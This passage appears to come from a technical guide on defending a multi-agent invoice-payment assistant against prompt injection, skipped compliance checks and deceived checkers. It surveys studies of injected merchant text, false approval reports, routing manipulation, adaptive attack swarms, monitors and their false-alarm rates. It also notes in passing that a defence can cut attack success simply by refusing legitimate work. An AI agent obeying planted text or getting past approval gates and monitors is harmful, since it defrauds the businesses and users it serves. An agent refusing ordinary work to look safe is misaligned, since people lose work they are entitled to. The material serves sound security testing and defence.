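Some designs sign more than approvals. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) signs every call between agents and tools, and the signature covers the arguments and the policy that applies. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) signs every prompt and includes the signature of the prompt it came from, which creates a chain back to the user's request. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), signed hand-offs carry the user's authorisation from one agent to the next so that a provider can bill for the work.

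Signatures can stop an attacker from impersonating an agent or altering its messages in transit. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) uses them against services that rewrite a model's tool calls before they reach the agent, an attack the paper distinguishes from prompt injection. For high-risk systems, Microsoft recommends that agents prove their identity cryptographically and that orchestrators reject any role an agent merely claims.

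Paul and Nandy go further and argue that signing messages prevents several kinds of injection between agents, because injected instructions can't forge a signature. But the attacker often doesn't need to forge one. If a note in an invoice leads the reader agent to report falsely that compliance has approved the payment, the agent's software will sign that report with its genuine key. The signature proves only that the agent sent the report. In their own tests, signing alone didn't reduce direct injection or injection through tool outputs.

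*Protecting Context and Prompts* adds a separate model that scores how far each new prompt has drifted from the user's request. This may catch a misled agent, but the signatures can't guarantee that the model's judgement is correct.

Online shopping provides a clearer test. AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by AI agents, signs the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, attacked it by changing only the text that a merchant controls, such as product descriptions. They tested three attacks on the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default:

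| Effect on the shopping agent | Attack success |
|---|---|
| It looks up another user's payment details | 90% |
| It fills the cart with something other than what the user saw | 56% |
| It chooses a more expensive product because of a claim about stock or product history | 73.3% |

The altered carts still passed every protocol check. Louck and colleagues' defence ties each lookup of payment details to the current session and compares each item in the cart with its listing. These checks stopped the attacks on payment details and cart contents without false alarms. They couldn't detect the more expensive product, because the cart matched the listing, so the defence asks the user to confirm spending that the original request didn't authorise.

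Similarly, an approval record can prove which payment the compliance agent approved, but not that the agent was right to approve it.

### When the checker is deceived

If the compliance agent believes an attacker's text, its approval will produce a valid record for a bad payment. The risk is greatest when the agent judges a summary that the reader wrote, because the attacker may have influenced the summary. The compliance agent should instead receive the exact payment request and use read-only tools to fetch the evidence itself:

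- the purchase order and the amount still unpaid
- the supplier's account number and when it last changed
- the delivery record
- the employee's original request

*ToolFence* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for a model that judges tool calls. The judge receives the authenticated user request, the tool's name and its exact arguments, each labelled as coming from the user, a particular tool or the agent's model. The judge denies the call if it is unsure. If it needs more evidence, it can name a read-only tool from a fixed list, but it can't add arguments or other instructions. This limit also makes it harder for an attacker to pass instructions to other agents through the judge's reply.

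The compliance agent shouldn't read the supplier's free text unless it has to. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes "judgment integrity", which requires that changes to irrelevant text never change a decision. For example, two invoices with the same order, amount and account should get the same verdict however persuasive their notes are. A compliance agent that never receives the notes can't be influenced by them. If it does read them, developers can test only some of the possible wordings.

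Some judgements require reading the text, such as whether a description of goods fits the order. A separate model without tools could read the description and send the compliance agent only a typed result, such as "fits" or "unclear", so an instruction injected into the description couldn't reach the agent and make it ignore a changed account number.

A second check helps most when it uses different evidence. Let p be the chance that an attack fools the compliance agent, and q the chance that an attack that fools the compliance agent also fools the second check. If both must approve, the attack succeeds with probability p × q. Suppose p is 10%. If the checks fail independently and q is also 10%, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. If both checks use the same model and read the same misleading note, q might be 80%, and the attack would succeed 8% of the time.

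Calling the supplier on a number already on file is likely to add more protection than running a second copy of the compliance agent. The call and the compliance check should each produce their own record, and the gateway should require both records. This will block more legitimate payments. If each check independently refuses 3% of them, together they refuse 1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9%.

### Human approvers

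A person's approval can produce the same type of record if the person gives it in an application that no agent can operate. The person can still be deceived, or may never receive the request. Microsoft's June 2026 findings ranked bypass of human approval as the failure its testers exploited most consistently. The findings include several attacks that began with outside content and ended in serious harm, such as stolen data, with no human action after someone had started the agent. Microsoft describes the frequency of bypasses as very high but gives no rates in its announcement.

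Microsoft's recommendations address both problems. Fixed rules should determine when to ask a person, and the approval screen should describe the underlying tool call instead of repeating the agent's description. Actions that are hard to reverse or could do widespread damage should need stricter approval. Microsoft also recommends splitting combined actions into their parts before the approver sees them, and watching for unusual numbers or patterns of requests.

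Splitting an action into parts makes each part easier to inspect, but it can hide their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with a ledger that shows the approver the user's original intent, the exact pending action, and what that action would do when combined with earlier ones. An automatic monitor based on the same approach sharply reduced how many unsafe actions went through. That result supports using the monitor as a gate, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions when they see the ledger.

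When the gateway holds the second half of a split 9,000-euro invoice for approval, the screen could show:

- **Employee's request:** pay the invoices that arrived this morning
- **Pending payment:** 4,500 euros to supplier A, account ending 9902
- **Total with this payment:** 9,000 euros to this supplier in 30 days
- **Account history:** number changed three days ago

The gateway and the company's records can supply all of this without using any text from the invoice or the agents. The recent change of account gives the approver a specific reason to phone the supplier before paying.

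## Testing whether a check can be skipped and watching for it in use

A company that has built a gateway, a hand-off table and approval records still has to find out whether they work together. It can attack a copy of the assistant before release. Once the assistant handles real invoices, the company can compare the payments that left the bank with the approvals that should have come first.

### Four results for every run

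Many studies of prompt injection report a single attack success rate, and they define success in different ways. To study skipped checks, a tester should record four yes-or-no results for each run:

1. Did the route change, compared with the routes the same task takes without an attack?
2. Did the system omit the check? It did if it requested the sensitive action before the named check had examined that exact action.
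3. Did the attacker's action take effect?
4. Did the user's own task succeed?

In the invoice assistant, these results can come apart in several ways:

| What happened | Route changed | Check omitted | Attacker's action completed | User's task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator calls the reader an extra time, then pays the right supplier | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| It skips compliance, and the gateway refuses the payment | Yes | Yes | No | No |
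| It skips compliance, and both the attacker and the real supplier get paid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The compliance agent runs but believes a false note, and only the attacker gets paid | No | No | Yes | No |
| The orchestrator stops before compliance or payment | Yes | No | No | No |

A tester who counted only stolen payments would miss the second case, where the orchestrator failed and the gateway worked. The fourth case would count as a successful attack, but restricting the orchestrator's routes wouldn't have prevented it.

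*LivePI* (2026) separates two of these results by having GPT-5.3 judge both whether the attack influenced the run and whether the attacker reached the goal. The judge's instructions forbid counting an attack as successful just because the planted text appears in an email or a tool's output. A routing test rarely needs a model as judge, because ordinary code can read most of the results from the log.

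The fourth result has to be measured both with and without attacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a defence can lower attack success by refusing work. For example, a compliance agent that refused every invoice would never approve a bad one, but it would also block legitimate payments. The scoring also has to check the order of the agent's actions. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), Agent Security Bench, a widely used test, gives an agent full marks for calling the right tools in the wrong order, so an assistant that paid an invoice before asking compliance would pass.

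### Running the attacks in a sandbox

The test needs a copy of the assistant with the same models, instructions, agents and routing code as the real one. The copy gets invented suppliers, no working credentials, and a simulated bank that records each request and returns realistic replies. The tester should also block the copy's outside connections, because a misled code agent can do harm unrelated to the bank.

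Before any attack, the tester runs each legitimate task at least ten times and records the routes. Models vary from run to run, so a single run isn't enough to tell whether an attack changed the route. The tester then sets an attack goal, such as a payment of 4,900 euros to a test account without a compliance verdict, and plants content in one channel at a time.

| Channel | Where to plant the content |
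|---|---|
| The user's request | The request itself, or an email that the employee pastes into it |
| Content that agents read | An invoice, an attachment or a database field |
| Status and error reports | A file whose text resembles an error or a status message when the reader opens it |
| Agent descriptions | The description of an outside agent |
| Displayed names and brands | The name or model label of an outside agent |

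The tester should plant text only where an attacker could. Writing a false status report directly into the orchestrator's conversation is a useful experiment, but it doesn't test whether an invoice can make the reader produce that report.

Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the set the agent had chosen, then counted any call to those tools as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, attack success fell from about 70% to 9.25%, so most of the apparent success had come from the benchmark adding the attacker's tools itself.

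Planted text should also leave the real task intact. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection overwrote the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so the agent failed even if it ignored the attack. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected this and some overly strict scoring, GPT-4o's task success under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. The position of the text may matter too. *INFUSE* (2026) places each attack before, after or inside the original content, or in place of it, and uses code to check for effects such as a changed file.

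*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three conditions, and a routing test can use the same ones:

- the system without the defence, under a standard attack
- the system with the defence, under the same attack
- the system with the defence, under an attack that adapts to it

The first condition is the control. If the attack fails without the defence, its failure with the defence is no evidence that the defence works.

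In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees what each attempt did and revises the next one. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, using eight teams of two agents, with up to 20 attempts per agent. The agents share notes and can build on the best attempts so far. An attempt scores 0.4 if the target model calls the right tool and up to 0.6 more for the right arguments, so the attackers can see when they are getting closer. A test for skipped checks could likewise add points for a changed route, an omitted check and a completed payment.

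The tester should act as if an attacker controlled every agent and send bad requests directly to the gateway: one with no approval record, one with a changed account number, one with an expired record, and two at the same moment with the same record. The gateway runs ordinary code, so a few such requests can test each rule. Planted text is a poor way to test the gateway because it may never cause the agents to send these requests.

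### What Paul and Nandy tested

Paul and Nandy come closest to measuring routing manipulation as a separate attack. Their system has six agents: an orchestrator and specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The agents' instructions told them to reject unauthorised requests, and the baseline system had no other defence.

Two security researchers wrote the first attacks by hand. They then used templates to vary the names and formatting, and revised the attacks that failed, until they had 50 for each of 14 types. They ran every attack on three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest of the three success rates.

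| Where the attack acts | Attack types and success rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Overridden instructions 22%, impersonated role 18%, hijacked task 16% | 19% |
| Tool outputs | Poisoned document 48%, injected API response 44%, altered output format 38%, poisoned tool description 42% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | Poisoned response 36%, context window pollution 28%, imitated system message 34%, manipulated delegation 26% | 31% |
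| The orchestrator's coordination | Routing manipulation 32%, poisoned combination of results 28%, suppressed termination 24% | 28% |

A route can also change when manipulated delegation makes an agent request work from agents outside the intended path, or when a poisoned tool description changes which tool the agent chooses.

Paul and Nandy then added four defences, first one at a time and later together. Signing gives each message a signature and a record of its origin. Sanitisation checks each message's format and length and uses a classifier to look for instructions. Restricted tool access gives each agent only the tools its role needs. Anomaly detection compares messages with a graph of permitted messages. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded.

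| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitisation | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Restricted tool access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing and sanitisation added 225 milliseconds (4.7%) to a task with 15 messages. The paper reports that restricted tool access stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role.

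Paul and Nandy's slides place the paper in a workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, although the paper's footer suggests the main proceedings. The Agents in the Wild workshop (2026) had double-blind review but welcomed ongoing work and was non-archival, so the paper deserves less weight than one in the main proceedings.

### How far to trust the 32%

In this study, an attack succeeds if an agent acts outside its permitted scope, so handing compliance work to the code agent could count as a success even if it caused no harm. The 32% is therefore the closest of the four results above to a rate of changed routes, and it could be well above the rate of completed harmful actions.

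The sample is also small. A 32% success rate in 50 attempts means 16 successes. For small yes-or-no samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) both recommend the Wilson interval. For a success rate p in n attempts, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.32 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 21% to 46%. Routing manipulation could therefore be less common than context window pollution (28%) or more common than poisoned responses (36%).

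Even this interval is too generous, because Paul and Nandy reported the highest of three results. If all three models had a true rate of 25% and their results varied independently, the highest result would average about 30%. All three models are also old, so the reported rate is a poor guide to current models.

Several of the paper's numbers don't fit together:

- Weighting the four baseline averages by the number of attack types gives the stated total of 31.2%. The same calculation for the combined defences gives 3.2%, but the paper states 4.2%.
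- Anomaly detection leaves 4.5% of attacks on the orchestrator's coordination. Three types with 50 attempts each make 150 attempts, and 4.5% of 150 is 6.75. Six successes would be 4.0% and seven would be 4.7%.
- The text counts the orchestrator as a target of eight attack types, while the table of attacks names it for nine.

These may be slips in a short paper, and a fall from 31% to either 3% or 4% would still be large. But the decimals aren't reliable enough to use in a risk calculation.

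The claim that anomaly detection "catches 84%" of attacks on the orchestrator appears to be based on the drop in successful attacks from 28% to 4.5%, an 84% reduction, and not on a separate count of alarms. The detector can only read messages and doesn't make the agents wait, and the paper doesn't explain how it stops an attack before the harm is done.

The defence results are also averages for each category, so routing manipulation could account for all the remaining successes against the orchestrator. Its success rate with anomaly detection would then be 13.5%, not 4.5%.

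### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts and the assistant never omits the compliance check. If the true rate of omission is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

| Attempts without an omission | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
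|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 attempts, 3 divided by the number of attempts is close enough. (The Wilson interval for 0 in 50 extends a little further, to 7.1%, because it allows for error in both directions.)

A 1% chance of skipping the check may still be too high for payments, because an attacker who can send 100 invoices has a 63% chance of skipping it at least once. This is a good reason to have a gateway that refuses a payment if the check was skipped.

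Attempts are rarely independent. If 300 attempts consist of 30 wordings repeated ten times, and each wording either always works or never does, the test has only 30 independent results. The upper limit on the success rate rises from 1.0% to 9.5%. In experiments on how language models play games, *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) found that allowing for shared prompts and settings widened the uncertainty intervals by a median factor of 4.1. A tester who can run only a fixed number of attempts should therefore try more kinds of attack before repeating any.

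### Why an adaptive attacker can undo a clean result

The calculation applies only to attacks like those in the test. Real attackers choose their own attacks and can keep changing them until one works.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One of the defences highlights the trusted text, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these two, fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the attacker's action as a step the system had to complete before the user's task. An orchestrator could easily find such a step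 plausible, because its job is to decide what has to happen next.

The models in that study are no longer current, but Kurakin and colleagues found the same problem in late 2026. They gave each target model 100 tasks and tried to make it call a tool unrelated to the task. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 tasks when the attackers were three weaker Gemini models with 150 attempts per task. (A second table in the paper gives 99.1% for one of the three.) A tester who applied the calculation above to the 100 out of 100 result would have concluded that at most 3% of such tasks were vulnerable. When the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, the target resisted in 87 tasks, and in 66 when the attacker could use all 320 attempts. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each resisted in 1 task.

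These experiments used a single agent, harmless goals and no defences outside the model, so they don't measure how often an attacker could get a payment past a check. But choosing a tool is much like choosing an agent, and an orchestrator that resisted attacks may only have faced weak attackers.

Paul and Nandy's results have the same limitation, because they revised their attacks to get past the agents' instructions but used a fixed set to test the other defences. Their sanitiser builds on one by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, which stopped every standard attack in one part of AgentDojo. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried more deceptive attacks, and then ones that adapted to the sanitiser, 30% succeeded, compared with 75.5% against PromptArmor, a rival defence.

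*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with adaptive attacks. PIGuard, a classifier, had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it 28% of the time. Five of the ten defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, and only one of these, Progent, did the same against adaptive attacks. Progent enforces a policy on tool calls. A hand-off table and a gateway rely on the same principle, so testers should look mainly for routes and credentials that bypass them. Defences that depend on a model's judgement need the most adaptive testing, and the developer should repeat it whenever the model changes or stronger attackers become available.

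### Finding payments without an approval

If every payment needs an approval record, a company can monitor the assistant with an exact query:

```
for each payment on the bank statement:

    find the approval record that the gateway used for it

    raise an alarm if:
        there is no record
        another payment used the same record
        the signature is invalid
        the amount or account differs from the record
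        the payment came before the approval or after it expired
```

The list of payments has to come from the bank. If a code agent found an old copy of the credential and made a transfer without the gateway, that transfer wouldn't appear in the gateway's log.

The query doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the invoice or which route the task took. It will raise some false alarms for bank fees or payments that an employee made by hand, but the company can give these their own records. It finds an unapproved payment only after the bank has processed it, and it misses any payment that a deceived compliance agent approved.

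A second query can give an earlier warning by finding refused requests, such as the orchestrator naming the payment agent before compliance has approved anything. Orchestrators sometimes do this by mistake, but several refusals after invoices from the same sender would justify a closer look, even though no money has moved.

### Anomaly detection on routes

Some harmful actions, such as sending a customer a misleading report, have no approval record to compare. A company can instead look for runs that differ from normal ones. SentinelAgent, the monitor that He and colleagues designed, adds a second, dynamic graph to its map of permitted interactions. This graph records what the agents and tools do during a run, with the time and content of each interaction.

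SentinelAgent examines the dynamic graph at three levels. It checks each node for an agent or tool acting outside its role, and each edge for injected instructions in the message. It also compares the whole path with a library of known attack paths, which a language model drafts and security experts correct. If a path matches but the node and edge checks find nothing wrong, SentinelAgent repeats them with stricter settings. If they still find nothing, it passes the case to a person.

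He and colleagues rejected the simpler rule of flagging every unexpected path because it would cause too many false alarms. Flagging known attack paths can also cause false alarms. In the example based on Magentic-One, one attack path goes from the file-reading agent through the orchestrator to the code-running agent. A typical harmless task described in the paper uses the same two agents in the same order, to open a document and then analyse it.

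In the published run, a file contained a fake error and a script. The code-running agent warned that the script might be unsafe, the orchestrator asked the user to confirm, and the user said yes. The script then uploaded a private settings file to an outside server. SentinelAgent detected the attack, but the paper gives no detection or false alarm rates. He and colleagues also acknowledge that hostile text could mislead the language models in the monitor.

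A graph that doesn't record the order of calls can miss a skipped check. In its graphs, *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly detectors, draws an edge from one agent to another whenever the second follows the first. Suppose the orchestrator calls the compliance agent and then the payment agent in one run, and reverses the order in another. If both agents reply to the orchestrator, the two graphs have the same edges, even though in the second run the payment was made before the check. The times in SentinelAgent's graph would show the difference. But a developer who can write "compliance must come before payment" as a rule for the monitor can also enforce it in code, and then has little need of anomaly detection for this attack.

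### Most alarms will be false

As in the earlier example of the message classifier, suppose that 10 tasks in 10,000 contain an attack. A detector catches 84% of the attacks, taking Paul and Nandy's figure at face value. They give no false alarm rate for their detector (the 2.3% in their paper belongs to the sanitiser), so assume that it flags 2% of harmless tasks. The share of alarms that are real is

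(10 × 0.84) / (10 × 0.84 + 9,990 × 0.02) = 8.4 / 208.2 ≈ 4%

An employee would have to review about 208 alarms to find 8 attacks, which would take about 35 hours at ten minutes per alarm. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half the alarms to be real.

Actual detectors can have a much higher false alarm rate than the assumed 2%. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes one, trained on 35,000 artificial records of agent runs, that flagged 66.7% of harmless data. At that rate, the company would get more than 6,600 false alarms.

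The disruption from false alarms also depends on how the system responds to them. *TrajAD* (2026) halts a run before its next step when it finds an anomaly, which could prevent a payment but would also interrupt about 200 harmless tasks in this example. A company could let the detector interrupt only tasks that are about to take a sensitive action, and use the other alarms to choose which runs to read.

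### What to log

Many tracing tools already record which agent acted and how control moved. *GRADE* (2026) points out that such a record leaves out what each step depended on. To investigate a skipped check, a company needs to know which text the orchestrator had received when it chose the payment agent. The log should include:

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Any event | The time, the task number and the version of the software |
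| Content enters the system | Its source, a hash, and the agent that read it |
| Routing decision | The agents available, their names and descriptions as shown, the model's choice, and the text it received |
| Hand-off | The sender, the receiver and the exact instruction |
| Check | The checker, the evidence it used, the verdict and the approval record's number |
| Tool call | The exact arguments, the credential and the result |
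| Refusal or error | The rule or failure that caused it, and what the system did next |

Ordinary code should write these entries to storage that no agent can change. If the agents wrote their own log, an injected claim of approval could be recorded as fact. The log will contain bank details and the attacker's text, so the company should limit who can read it and shouldn't feed it to an agent that can take sensitive actions.

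### What to do when an alarm goes off

If the exact query finds an unapproved payment, speed matters because the bank may still be able to stop it. The company can respond in this order:

1. Ask the bank to recall the payment, and hold any other payments to that account.
2. If the payment bypassed the gateway, cancel the bank credential. Every payment will stop until the gateway has a new one, but the attacker may still be able to use the old one.
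3. Stop the task and save its log and state. Don't let the assistant retry or resume it, because the planted text may still be in the conversation.
4. Work backwards from the payment to the first routing decision that left the expected route, and then to the text behind it.
5. Search for other tasks that read the same text or paid the same account.
6. Close the route, repeat the deletion test, and add the attack to the sandbox tests.

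Software can help with the fourth step. *AgentTrace* (2026) traces failures in multi-agent systems back to their cause, and ranked the step that caused the failure first in 94.9% of 550 cases. But in its comparison with a language model, the prompt already named the step where the system failed. After a skipped check, every step may appear to have succeeded, so the investigator has to start from the payment.

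An alarm from the anomaly detector should get a milder response, since about 24 in 25 of these alarms would be false in the example above. The company can hold the task's sensitive actions while someone compares the task's route with the approval records. If a payment has no matching record, the full procedure applies. If all the records match, the reviewer should still check whether the compliance agent relied on text from the invoice.
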